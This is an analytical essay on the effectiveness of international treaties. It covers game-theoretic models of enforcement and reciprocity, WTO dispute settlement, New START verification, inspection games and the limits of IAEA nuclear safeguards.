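In *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) examined whether treaties achieved their purposes, a broader question than whether states obeyed them. A state can comply fully with a pollution treaty that fails to make the air cleaner. The team searched 11 databases and went through 24,096 records to find 224 quantitative evaluations, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. They then used a *meta-analysis* to combine the estimates from the 82 higher-quality studies statistically.

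Only treaties on trade and finance consistently produced their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian issues, maritime matters and security, enforcement was the only design choice that showed potential to improve results. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, a policy brief by Poirier and Hoffman, gives financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies as examples of enforcement. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with greater effectiveness. This counts against the managerial school, which expects transparency to do much to improve compliance.

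Other results fit the managerial school better. The treaties that had an effect seemed to work mainly through socialisation and norms, as governments came to see certain conduct as expected of them. Studies of ratification found much smaller effects, and Hoffman reported that studies of entry into force, when the treaty's obligations begin, found none. This pattern suggests that the law itself did little, though it would also appear if states signed treaties when they were already changing their behaviour.

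The review is a poor guide to any particular treaty. More than 250,000 international treaties exist, according to York University's *Do international treaties actually work?* (2022), so the review's 224 studies could cover only a tiny and unrepresentative share. *Effects of the Convention on the Rights of the Child*, which evaluates that treaty's effects on child deaths and vaccination, notes that earlier findings on human rights treaties varied by treaty and by type of analysis. It attributes weak results partly to governments that ratify with no intention of complying, for example to gain admission to an international organisation.

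Arms control is especially hard to study in this way. A statistician can compare many countries that joined a trade agreement with many that did not, but a missile treaty may have only two parties and no comparable pair outside it. Secret violations also distort the data. A 1985 assessment of the Biological Weapons Convention based on official declarations would have wrongly counted the Soviet Union as compliant. A weak average effect for security treaties therefore does not show that any one of them failed, and the apparent benefit of enforcement may not carry over to an agreement between nuclear powers. Poirier and Hoffman wrote only that enforcement "could lead to" more effective treaties.

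### One treaty clause, two readings

Finance was one of the areas where treaties seemed to work, but even there researchers can draw opposite conclusions from the same data. Under Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding treaty, members promise not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as purchases of imports. Members choose when to accept this obligation and cannot formally withdraw from it. The Fund offers no direct reward for doing so.

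In a 2000 study of up to 133 IMF members between 1967 and 1997, the political scientist Beth Simmons found that states that had accepted Article VIII were up to 27 percentage points less likely to restrict payments than comparable states that had not. She argued that accepting it put a government's reputation at stake, because investors and traders would lose confidence in a government that broke its commitment.

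von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, reanalysed the data and noticed that behaviour had changed before the signatures. In the four years or so before states signed, the share with restrictions fell from 70 to 31 per cent. The Fund generally encouraged members to accept Article VIII only after they had removed most or all of their restrictions. Signing might therefore have identified governments that already wanted open payments, without making them any more likely to keep them. Von Stein called this *screening*, as opposed to *constraining*.

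To separate the treaty's effect from governments' own preferences, von Stein modelled the decision to sign together with the decision to restrict payments. Each decision depends on measured conditions, such as economic growth, and on an unmeasured term, μ for signing and ε for restricting payments. If μ and ε are unrelated, an ordinary regression can give a fair estimate of the treaty's effect. If they are negatively correlated, because the governments keenest to sign are also the least inclined to restrict payments, the regression overstates the treaty's effect by including the results of those governments' own preferences. Von Stein estimated this correlation at −0.53 for signatories. After correcting for it, she found that the commitment made states 13 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions in their first year without them, but that the effect almost disappeared after that.

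Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain governments. A government that intends to comply is more likely to sign, and once it has signed, it has more to lose by breaking its promise. A government that removes restrictions to qualify is also responding to the treaty, so some of the change before signature may be part of the treaty's effect.

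They also objected to von Stein's statistics. When they set the correlations in her model to zero, which assumes no hidden selection, the estimated effect for states one year past their last restriction rose only from 12.9 to 16.4 points. Most of the gap between her result and the original 27 points therefore came from other modelling choices, especially how each model accounted for time.

Simmons and Hopkins then paired signatories with non-signatories that had similar economies, similar records of restrictions and similar signs of political will, such as openness to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely to restrict payments, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.9 to 43.1 points. The method cannot correct for unmeasured differences between governments, which were von Stein's original concern. Article VIII probably constrained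 governments for a year or two after they removed restrictions, but the effect could have been slight or very large.

### What this means for a demanding security treaty

Article VIII was an easy test compared with a demanding arms treaty. Banks and traders soon notice when a government blocks payments, and blocking them brings no military advantage. A state that secretly builds forbidden weapons may gain such an advantage, and its reputation suffers only if somebody finds out. High compliance with treaties in general therefore gives little reason to expect governments to keep a demanding security treaty on good faith alone.

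Screening could still help if negotiators required states to make a substantial, visible sacrifice before joining, such as dismantling equipment in front of inspectors. This would deter governments that intend to cheat. The Biological Weapons Convention had no such test, so the Soviet Union could join while giving up almost nothing. But even good screening becomes less effective over time. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII had little power to hold a state once the conditions that led it to sign had changed, and those conditions are likely to change during a long-lived security treaty.

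Screening also keeps some states out. Downs compared two groups of environmental agreements. Seven began with a few committed members and strong enforcement, while fourteen began with broad membership and soft obligations. The small agreements typically achieved deeper cooperation, and their membership grew by an average of 308 per cent. Nearly a third of the broad ones appeared to have achieved nothing. But he warned that starting with a few members will not always suit security agreements. A missile treaty that leaves out the main rival, for example, would be of little use.

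The evidence also does not show that a security treaty needs a formal penalty clause. The INF Treaty and START had none, and Washington and Moscow still destroyed thousands of weapons. If either had caught the other cheating, it could have stopped destroying its own weapons or built new ones.

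## Reciprocity and the threat to stop complying

The simplest form of reciprocity is a threat to rearm if the other side cheats. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention allows such a response to a material breach. But the threat deters cheating only if a state would lose more from the end of the agreement than it would gain by cheating. Economists and political scientists study this comparison using the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

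### The repeated game

Suppose that two states have agreed to limit their missiles. Every year each state decides whether to comply or cheat, without knowing what the other will do. Its payoff for the year depends on both decisions:

| | The other state complies | The other state cheats |
|---|---|---|
| This state complies | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| This state cheats | T = 5 | P = 1 |

The letters stand for reward, sucker, temptation and punishment. Any numbers with T > R > P > S would make the game a prisoner's dilemma. If the states played it only once, each would do better by cheating, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other complied and 1 rather than 0 if the other cheated. Both would therefore cheat and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by complying.

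Repetition changes this, because a state that cheats this year may be worse off in later years as a result. Its *discount factor*, δ, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much it values those later years. A payoff of 1 is worth δ today if it comes next year and δ² if it comes the year after. A government has a low δ if it is impatient, expects to lose office soon or doubts that the agreement will last anyway.

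The harshest threat is to comply until the other side cheats and then never comply again, a strategy known as the *grim trigger*. If both states follow it and neither cheats, each gets R every year, which is worth R + δR + δ²R + …, or R/(1 − δ). A state that cheats gets T in the first year and P in every later year, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

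Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is what a state gains by cheating for a year, and the denominator is how far its payoff falls once the other side retaliates. With the payoffs in the table, the fraction is 2/4, so the threat works if δ is at least 0.5.

S does not appear in the condition because a state that is thinking of cheating compares only its own payoffs. But S matters a great deal to the victim, and a state may refuse to sign if being cheated even once would be a disaster. The condition also shows only that compliance can last, because if each state expects the other to cheat, both will cheat no matter how much they value the future.

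### What a detection lag does

So far the victim has responded to a breach after one year. Fearon (1998) included a detection lag in his version of the game in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*. He pointed out that if states could notice and answer a breach instantly, they would gain nothing by cheating and there would be no enforcement problem.

If the lag is k years, the violator gets T for k years and P after that. The same steps as before then give

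δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

Because δ is less than 1, δ^k shrinks as the lag grows. With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 0.5. At δ = 0.9 the agreement survives a lag of six years, since 0.9⁶ is 0.53, but not seven, since 0.9⁷ is 0.48. At δ = 0.8 it survives only three. A bigger prize for cheating shortens these times sharply:

| Discount factor | Longest lag if T = 5 | Longest lag if T = 9 |
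|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 years | 5 years |
| 0.9 | 6 years | 2 years |
| 0.8 | 3 years | 1 year |

Other governments took at least fourteen years to confirm the Soviet biological weapons programme, which is longer than any lag in the table.

Lopsided agreements are also more fragile. If the missile treaty gave one state 2 a year and the other 4, the state with the worse terms would have more reason to cheat. Its fraction would be 3/4, and at δ = 0.9 the longest lag would fall from six years to two. Fearon found that agreements between equally powerful states are easiest to enforce when the terms are most even. A weaker state will accept worse terms because it has more to lose if cooperation ends.

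Retaliation does not have to be permanent if detection is quick. With a detection lag of one year and δ = 0.9, two years of mutual cheating are enough to deter a violation, because the violator gains 2 in the first year and then loses 2 in each of the next two. With a lag of six years, the punishment would have to last 21 years. All these figures assume that the violator's payoff drops to P once the others respond. That assumption would be wrong if cheating had given the violator a lead the others could not undo.

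### Why deeper agreements need longer punishments

Downs and colleagues used a tariff version of the game to support their claim that deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. Two governments each want to protect their own producers at home and have them sell freely in the other's market. Without a treaty, both set tariffs of 100 per cent. The treaty cuts both tariffs by the same amount, and if one government cheats, both return to 100 per cent for a fixed number of periods.

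A deeper cut makes the treaty more valuable to both sides, but the gain from cheating grows faster. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, which corresponds to an interest rate of about 5 per cent, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a punishment that lasts two periods. Longer punishments can support deeper cuts, though each extra period adds less. Even endless punishment supports a cut of at most 37.19 per cent, which would leave tariffs at about 63 per cent.

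That ceiling follows from the payoffs that Downs and colleagues chose, so it is not an estimate of what real governments can achieve. Industrial countries have cut their tariffs by much more since the 1940s. Downs and colleagues acknowledged that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas had produced more cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute settlement combined. In the game, these changes lower T, as when a government no longer wants to protect its steelmakers, or raise R, so a given threat can support a deeper agreement.

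The model also separates deterrence from fairness. A punishment deters if the violator loses at least as much as it gained from the violation. The punishment need not match the harm to the victim, which may be much larger or smaller than that gain.

### False alarms

In the basic game, each state sees correctly what the other has done. Real governments have to rely on satellite pictures, intercepted messages and trade statistics, and they sometimes misread them. Under the grim trigger, one false alarm ends the agreement for good. With a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm each year, an agreement that nobody ever breaks has about a 40 per cent chance of collapsing within ten years.

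A milder strategy, *tit for tat*, copies whatever the other side did last time. Suppose state A mistakes a lawful rocket launch by state B for a forbidden missile test and retaliates the next year. B had complied, so it sees A's retaliation as a breach and retaliates the year after, when A has gone back to complying. The two then take turns retaliating, each getting 5 one year and 0 the next, for an average of 2.5 a year instead of 3. A second mistake could leave both cheating all the time. Abram and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues quote, warned of "a long echo of alternating retaliations", a phrase from the political scientist Robert Axelrod. They thought this danger would often outweigh the harm of overlooking a minor breach.

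States can reduce the danger by forgiving a first offence or waiting for more evidence, but waiting lengthens the detection lag. In the example with δ = 0.8, an agreement that just survives a lag of three years would fail if the victim spent a fourth year confirming the violation. Better evidence is the only way to have both fewer false alarms and a quick response.

### Punishment that hurts the punisher

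A state that stops complying in response to a violation also gives up its own benefits from the agreement, so it has a reason to forgive the violator. Downs and Jones (2002), in *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, gave the example of oil producers that agree to limit output and to abandon the deal forever if anyone overproduces. One of them breaks the limit because it needs money to put down a rebellion, and the others carry out their threat. After a while, the violator's president proposes a return to the old limits, pointing out that her country has already lost more than it gained and that the price war is hurting everyone. The others would be better off accepting, and a producer that foresees this won't take the original threat very seriously.

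Economists call a punishment *renegotiation-proof* if the parties would never all prefer to cancel it. This condition rules out many harsh threats, including the simple form of the grim trigger. Downs and Jones noted that states have rarely, if ever, responded to a breach by ending the treaty and permanently refusing to sign a similar one.

But they preferred a different explanation for weak penalties. Complying is harder at some times than at others, and each government expects that it will sometimes want to break the rules itself. Free trade, for example, is harder to defend in a recession, when unemployed workers demand protection. Governments may therefore choose penalties high enough to stop constant cheating but low enough that they can occasionally cheat and accept the penalty. This makes sense for tariffs, which a government can lower again when the economy recovers, but it is much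 less attractive for a ban on weapons, where a single breach may be decisive.

Some threats to stop complying are empty because the state making them doesn't want to do what the agreement forbids. The United States had already given up biological weapons, partly because it saw little military use for them, so it could hardly have deterred the Soviet Union by threatening to resume its program.

### Many parties

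The difficulty grows with the number of parties. Scott Barrett, an economist who studies environmental treaties, showed in the 1990s that if punishments must be ones the countries would not later agree to drop, a treaty can hold many countries together only when it leaves them little better off than they would be acting alone.

Suppose, for example, that cutting pollution costs a country 10 and gives every party, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all the parties cut, each gains the number of parties minus 10. When one of them cheats, the others threaten to stop cutting for a year while the violator makes amends by cutting alone. Each of the others would then get 1 from the violator's cut. With 11 parties, they would also get 1 if they forgave the violator and everyone cut, so they lose nothing by carrying out the threat. With 50 parties, they would get 1 by carrying out the threat and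 40 by forgiving, so everyone knows they would rather forgive.

The 50 parties could instead assign the punishment to ten of them. Each of the ten would save 10 by not cutting and lose 10 from the extra pollution, so it would be no worse off. The violator would lose 10 after gaining 9, which is just enough to deter it at δ = 0.9. But the other 39 countries, which had done nothing wrong, would also lose 10 each, and the parties would first have to agree on who would punish.

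Downs and colleagues cited Barrett's view that the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, might not have made the world much better off than if each country had acted alone. The Protocol also restricted trade in these chemicals with countries outside it. Members could direct this penalty at particular states without producing more of the chemicals themselves.

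Even where punishment can be aimed, it also harms the party that carries it out, so each party would prefer that another do it. Under some treaties, the parties have nothing to withhold from a violator. Opinio Juris' *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (2008), a comment on a book by the legal scholar Andrew Guzman, argued that neither reciprocity nor retaliation explains why states would comply with the treaty that set up that court. If one government shelters its war criminals, another gains nothing by sheltering its own in response.

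### A long future makes bargaining harder

Reciprocity works best between states that expect to deal with each other for a long time. But Fearon argued that this expectation can also delay an agreement, because it gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms.

In his model, two states must choose between two deals before they can cooperate. Each prefers a different deal, but both would rather have either one than none, so each waits for the other to give way. The state that holds out longer gets better terms for as long as the agreement lasts. A patient government values those terms more and loses less by waiting. If the terms are worth an extra 1 a year, they are worth 10 in total to a government that discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, and 50 to one that discounts it by 2 per cent.

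Fearon worked through a case in which winning leaves a state 20 per cent better off than losing, measured against having no agreement. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, the states reach a deal within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average wait is one year. His formula implies an average wait of five years at a discount rate of 2 per cent. These are the longest delays the model produces, and the states may settle sooner.

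Cold War arms talks fit this account fairly well. In the 1950s the United States insisted on inspections and the Soviet Union refused them, so neither expected a deal it could enforce, and they did little serious bargaining. From the late 1950s the two governments negotiated for about six years over a ban on all nuclear tests, but they could not agree on how many inspections to allow. In 1963 they settled for a treaty that did not cover underground tests. Each side could detect a test in the atmosphere without inspectors and respond by resuming its own tests. Satellites later solved much of the monitoring problem for missiles, and the hardest questions in the talks that led to the 1972 agreements were which weapons to count and which side would make concessions.

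Some American officials also thought that delay favored the United States. John Foster Dulles, the secretary of state, wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Trade negotiators similarly held out in the Kennedy Round, a set of world trade talks in the 1960s, and made the decisive concessions only when the American president's authority to negotiate was about to expire in 1967.

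Fearon's result is less secure than the condition for enforcement. It assumes that states can choose only between two deals, whereas real negotiators can usually settle on something in between. He acknowledged that models with more possible compromises produce conflicting results, and that he had only sketched the historical evidence, not tested it systematically. The selection problem that complicates compliance figures also affects these cases. Scholars who study only serious negotiations will see many disputes over terms and few over cheating, even if fear of cheating has prevented other agreements.

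### Reputation

A violator may also lose the trust of states that it did not cheat. Reputation in this sense is reciprocity with third parties, which cooperate less with a state because of how it treated someone else. Suppose that a detected breach costs the violator an extra L a year in lost dealings with others. Its payoff after detection falls to P − L, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P + L).

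With the original numbers and L = 4, the right-hand side drops from 0.5 to 0.25. At δ = 0.9, the longest lag the agreement can survive rises from six years to thirteen. A large reputational loss could therefore make up for slow detection, and many scholars have treated reputation as the main reason states keep their treaties.

Downs and Jones argued that the loss is usually smaller than this, because a state has several reputations. When it breaks one agreement, others have reason to doubt its commitment only to agreements that similar events would make burdensome and that it values no more than the one it broke. In their example, the United States was behind on its dues to the United Nations but paid its bills to NATO, and officials at each organisation based their plans on how it treated that organisation. In 1999 the United States and its European allies fought Yugoslavia together during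 a trade dispute over bananas, and the dispute did not lead others to doubt the alliance.

Governments sometimes punish a breach in one area by withholding cooperation in another, as when they imposed sanctions on Iraq for obstructing weapons inspectors. Downs and Jones did not count this as an effect of reputation, because the governments were trying to force Iraq to change its conduct and had not concluded that it would also break its other promises.

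Reputation therefore protects strong states best. Governments highly value their relations with strong states, so a government that cheats a strong state shows that it might cheat almost anybody. Cheating a small state reveals much less. This applies to benefits that a state can withhold from a particular partner, such as market access. When a breach affects everyone, as with pollution, how important the whole agreement is to the violator matters more.

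The argument rests mostly on reasoning and well-chosen examples, and Downs and Jones said little was known about which agreements are linked in this way. They expected reputation to work best in trade and security, where the stakes are high and shocks spread to other agreements. A state caught breaking a major arms treaty might therefore lose a good deal of trust in its other security promises, but probably not in its fishing agreements.

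### Retaliation at the World Trade Organization

The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers the main global trade rules, has gone furthest in turning reciprocity into a legal procedure. A member that believes another has broken the rules must first try to settle the dispute through talks. If the talks fail, a panel hears the case, and either side can appeal to a standing tribunal, the Appellate Body. If the losing member still does not comply, the winner can ask for permission to retaliate, usually by raising tariffs on the loser's goods.

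This procedure deals with several of the weaknesses described above. A panel decides whether there was a breach, which reduces the risk of retaliation over a false alarm. The winner can aim its tariffs at the violator alone. Permission is also nearly automatic, because members can refuse it only by consensus, which would have to include the state that asked for it. Under the previous system, members authorised retaliation only once, and the United States often acted without permission. Between 1974 and 1994 it imposed or publicly threatened retaliation in half of the cases it took to the old system, according to Downs and colleagues. It did so under Section 301 of its Trade Act, and some scholars believe these threats persuaded other governments to accept stronger common procedures.

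WTO retaliation is still mild. The winner of a case may not retaliate by more than the trade it is losing, and it is not compensated for losses during the case, which can last for years. In the game, the violator receives T until the procedure is over. The limit is also not based on the violator's gain, which is what matters for deterrence. Such a limit suits governments that want to be able to break the rules occasionally for a known penalty.

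Retaliation also works better for large economies. In the banana dispute, the WTO allowed the United States in 1999 to retaliate against $191.4 million of European trade a year. The two sides settled in 2001. Ecuador, a much smaller economy, won permission in 2000 to retaliate for $201.6 million a year but never used it, because higher tariffs on European goods would have hurt its own consumers and firms more than Europe.

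The appeal stage has not worked since December 2019, because the United States has blocked all appointments to the Appellate Body. A state that loses before a panel can appeal to this tribunal, which has no members, and the ruling then never becomes final. WTO diplomats call this an appeal "into the void". In September 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods under Section 301 broke WTO rules. The United States appealed and kept the tariffs, which applied to about $370 billion of imports, as Do Hyun-jung (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper *Herald Business*.

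On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the 102nd such proposal, and the United States rejected it again, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). American officials say the Appellate Body invented rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and have listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

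In 2020 some members, including the European Union, China and Brazil, set up a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals between participants. The United States has not joined. The arrangement had 61 members by March 2026 and had resolved two appeals, according to the WTO's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, argued that its main value lies in its members' promise not to block rulings by appealing to the defunct Appellate Body.

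Okonjo-Iweala also calls it a myth that the dispute system no longer functions. Members had brought 55 cases since the paralysis began, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). They have also accepted some panel rulings without appealing and settled other disputes themselves. But that is only about eight cases a year over almost seven years, compared with more than twenty a year before 2019. The system still helps states that want a ruling, but it has lost most of its ability to constrain a powerful state that doesn't want one.

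Brazil is now testing this. At the November meeting it asked for a panel on new duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent that the United States had imposed after two Section 301 investigations. The United States objected, as the rules allow it to do once. Brazil can get its panel by asking again, but if it wins, the United States can block a final ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. Brazil would then have no authority to retaliate under WTO rules. It could raise its tariffs anyway. In 2021 the European Union gave itself the legal power to retaliate without WTO authorization when an opponent blocks a final ruling. Such retaliation still punishes the violator, but without a final ruling the other side can call it a breach and retaliate in turn.

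## Verification and its limits

How soon a victim can respond to a breach depends on verification, which has four steps. Each party declares what it has, the others monitor it from outside, inspectors check the declarations on site, and governments or a treaty body then assess whether the evidence shows a breach.

### The steps in practice: New START

New START, which Russia suspended in 2023, used all four. It required the United States and Russia to maintain a database of the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of their weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). The March 2012 update listed 1,737 warheads for the United States and 1,492 for Russia. The two sides also notified each other of movements, launches and other changes more than 2,200 times in roughly the first year, according to the State Department.

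A declaration gives the other side something definite to check. If a satellite photographs a missile at a place not listed in the database, its presence there contradicts the declaration, so nobody has to prove what the missile is for. Each side monitored the other mostly with satellites and other intelligence, which arms controllers call *national technical means*, and the treaty forbade interference with them.

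Each side could also make 18 inspections a year. The State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012) divides them into ten at sites with deployed weapons and eight at sites with only non-deployed ones. At a missile base, inspectors picked one missile at short notice and counted its warheads. According to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, the host could cover the warheads as long as their number stayed visible. This let inspectors check the count without learning the design.

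The previous treaty, START I, had allowed 28 short-notice inspections a year. Supporters of New START replied that one new inspection often covered what had taken two under START I, and that there was less to inspect. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, counted 35 Russian sites, compared with 70 in four former Soviet states under START I. But New START ended the permanent American monitoring of the missile factory at Votkinsk. Inspecting declared bases is a weaker check on missiles sent from the factory elsewhere.

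The last step, assessment, requires judging which breaches matter. The United States has traditionally called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it expects to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond, according to *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*. This standard allows small breaches. It also depends on the government acting on what it finds. Sceptics such as the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) doubt that it will, arguing that Washington plays down violations to protect the arms control process.

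### How likely detection has to be

Verification does not have to be perfect to deter. A party that cheats gains b if nobody finds out and loses c if somebody does. With a detection probability of p, it can expect

(1 − p)b − pc

from cheating, compared with zero from complying. Cheating stops being worthwhile when this sum is zero or less, which means that

p ≥ b/(b + c).

If a party gains b = 10 from cheating undetected and loses c = 5 if caught, the chance of detection must be at least 0.67 to deter it. If c rises to 40, a chance of 0.2 is enough. Inspections and penalties can therefore partly replace each other, and a treaty whose parties strongly object to inspectors could rely more on penalties.

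A penalty can make up for a low chance of detection only to a point. A weapon that would decide a war might be worth 1,000 to its owner, in which case a penalty of 40 deters a violation only if the chance of detection is at least 0.96. Deterrence also depends on the penalty the violator expects, which may be much lower than the one written in the agreement.

The chance of detecting a violation also depends on how long it lasts. A 20 per cent chance of detection each year gives a 67 per cent chance over five years (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). But a violator that needs only two years to finish its weapon has a 36 per cent chance of being detected before then.

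### What a sample can show

Inspectors can rarely visit every site, so they visit a sample. If a state declares 100 sites and breaks the rules at five of them, the chance that ten random visits include at least one of the five is

1 − (95/100 × 94/99 × … × 86/91) ≈ 0.42.

Each fraction is the chance that the next visit also goes to a site without a violation. With b at 10 and c at 5, the inspectors would need 20 visits, rather than ten, to deter this violation. With c at 40, they would need only five.

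A careful violator would use fewer sites. If it puts all its forbidden work in one place, ten visits have only a 0.10 chance of finding it, and inspectors would need 67 visits to raise that chance to 0.67. Inspectors may also fail to recognise violations at the sites they visit. If they overlook half of them, the original chance of 0.42 falls to about 0.23.

Even if inspectors visit every declared site and find nothing wrong, they learn nothing about sites the state has left off its list. Finding those sites takes other evidence, such as satellite images, trade records or testimony from a defector like Vladimir Pasechnik, who exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme.

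### False alarms

Inspectors also suspect innocent parties. Suppose a test detects 90 per cent of violations but also raises an alarm over 10 per cent of the parties that comply. If 50 out of 1,000 parties cheat, the test raises an alarm over 45 of them, and over 95 of the 950 that comply. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, about a third, are correct.

A second test of the same quality would help if its errors were independent of the first one's. About four in five of the parties that failed both tests would then be cheating. But requiring a party to fail both tests would miss 19 per cent of violations instead of 10, and the second test would take time. In practice, errors are seldom independent, since two analysts who look at the same photograph may misread it in the same way.

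False alarms weaken deterrence too, because a party that might suffer the penalty anyway has less reason to comply. If f is the chance of a false alarm and an alarm always brings the penalty, a complying party can expect to lose fc. The condition becomes

p ≥ (b + fc)/(b + c).

With b = 10, c = 40 and f = 0.1, the required chance of detection rises from 0.2 to 0.28, and an honest party loses 4 on average. Severe penalties reduce the number of inspections needed, but they make a state that intends to comply more reluctant to sign.

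### The inspection game

These calculations treat the chance of detection as fixed, but in practice inspectors choose when and where to look, and a violator tries to guess their choice. *On the Inspection Game*, by Ferguson and Melolidakis, reports that Melvin Dresher and Michael Maschler studied this contest in the 1960s in the context of checking for violations of arms control agreements.

Neither side should be predictable. A state cheats if it is sure there will be no inspection and complies if it is sure there will be one, in which case the inspection wastes money. In equilibrium both sides therefore act at random, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its options. Suppose an inspection costs the inspector 1 and always finds a breach, while a missed breach means a loss of 20. If the state gains 10 from an undetected breach and loses 5 when caught, the inspector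 inspects 67 per cent of the time, the figure from the deterrence condition. The state cheats 5 per cent of the time, because at that rate the inspector's expected loss from skipping an inspection is 20 × 0.05 = 1, the same as the cost of inspecting.

In this game, a heavier penalty reduces inspections but not cheating. If c rises to 40, the inspector saves money by cutting its inspections to 20 per cent, and the state still cheats 5 per cent of the time.

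This result assumes that the inspector makes a new decision each time. Maschler showed that the inspector does better if it can commit in advance. In the example with c = 5, an inspector that announces an inspection rate slightly above 67 per cent, and is certain to keep to it, gives the state a reason to comply every time. An inspectorate with a fixed budget and a public rule for drawing sites at random comes close to making such a commitment.

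Dresher's game also runs over several stages, with fewer inspections than stages. A small version has two months, one inspection and a state that can break the rules once. The inspector gains one point if it catches the breach and loses one if it misses. Its best plan is to inspect in the first month with probability of only one third, because once it has used its inspection, the state knows it can cheat safely in the second month. Even with this plan, the state gains a third of a point on average. A yearly quota like New START's has the same weakness, since a side that had used all 18 inspections by October would have had none left until the next treaty year.

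*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) presents the general problem as an extension of statistical testing. A statistician normally asks whether chance could explain an odd measurement, but an inspector must also consider that someone may have chosen the figures to look like chance. Inspectors who check the world's civilian nuclear material face this problem daily.

### Nuclear safeguards

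The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies *safeguards* to civilian nuclear programmes, chiefly by auditing nuclear material and inspecting the places that hold it. In 1977 an expert group gave the agency provisional figures for the variables in the calculations above, including the probabilities of detection and false alarm, the detection time and the amount of missing material that matters. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls this amount a *significant quantity*, roughly what a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for losses in production. The glossary also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb parts if everything else were ready.

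The agency sets its detection goals partly by these conversion times. Cochran (2005), in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, listed the goals for states where the agency has not ruled out secret nuclear work:

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days | 1 month |
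| The same, in unused fuel or chemical compounds | as above | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in used reactor fuel | as above | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

Cochran thought the goals for the most dangerous materials made little sense. American workers in 1945 took nine days or less to make the last uranium parts of the Hiroshima bomb, so a state could finish its parts well within the month that the agency allows itself. A month is also too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff would hardly have time to report to its governing board, and the board to the Security Council, before the state had its bomb. Cochran added that inspections were less frequent than the goals implied because money was short and member states resisted them.

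He also thought the agency's significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium were about eight times too high, but this objection is weaker. His organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that 1 kg of plutonium is enough only for a technically advanced state making a one-kiloton bomb. For a 20-kiloton bomb, roughly the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, it estimated that a state with little expertise would need 6 kg, not far from the agency's 8 kg.

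Measurement error is a harder problem. A small plant that extracts plutonium from 80 tonnes of used fuel a year handles about 800 kg of it, and its accounts are typically off by 0.5 to 1 per cent of that, which is 4 to 8 kg a year, or up to one significant quantity. Some commercial plants are ten times larger, and Cochran estimated that a state could divert a bomb's worth from one of them in about a month without detection. An alarm sensitive enough to detect such a diversion would also go off in response to ordinary measurement errors.

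Until the 1990s the agency concentrated on material at declared sites. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted these inspections. But the inspectors were sampling from an incomplete list, and Iraq hid a large nuclear weapons programme until its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War.

In 1993 the agency began looking for ways to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Its board adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. A state that accepts such a protocol reports more about its nuclear activities, including exports of certain equipment, and gives inspectors access to more places. The agency also began to analyse dust from inside enrichment plants, because particles in the dust can reveal that a plant has enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) judged that the changes since 1991 had greatly improved the system.

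Nuclear safeguards have not solved the problem of undeclared sites. Marvin Miller, whose work Cochran quoted, calculated that a secret centrifuge plant enriching enough uranium for one bomb a year would need about 500 square metres of floor and less than 100 kilowatts of power. It would also release very little material for outside sensors to detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency can draw a "broader conclusion" that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, but that conclusion rests on finding no sign of secret work.

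The protocol also binds only the states that accept it. India, Israel and Pakistan remain outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the agency's conclusions about them for 2024 covered only specified items, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency's conclusions about the treaty's five recognised nuclear powers covered only selected facilities.

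### When inspection helps an attacker

Even states that want an agreement often refuse the inspections the other side needs to be confident of their compliance. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argued in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspectors who learn enough to confirm compliance may also learn enough to help their government win a war.

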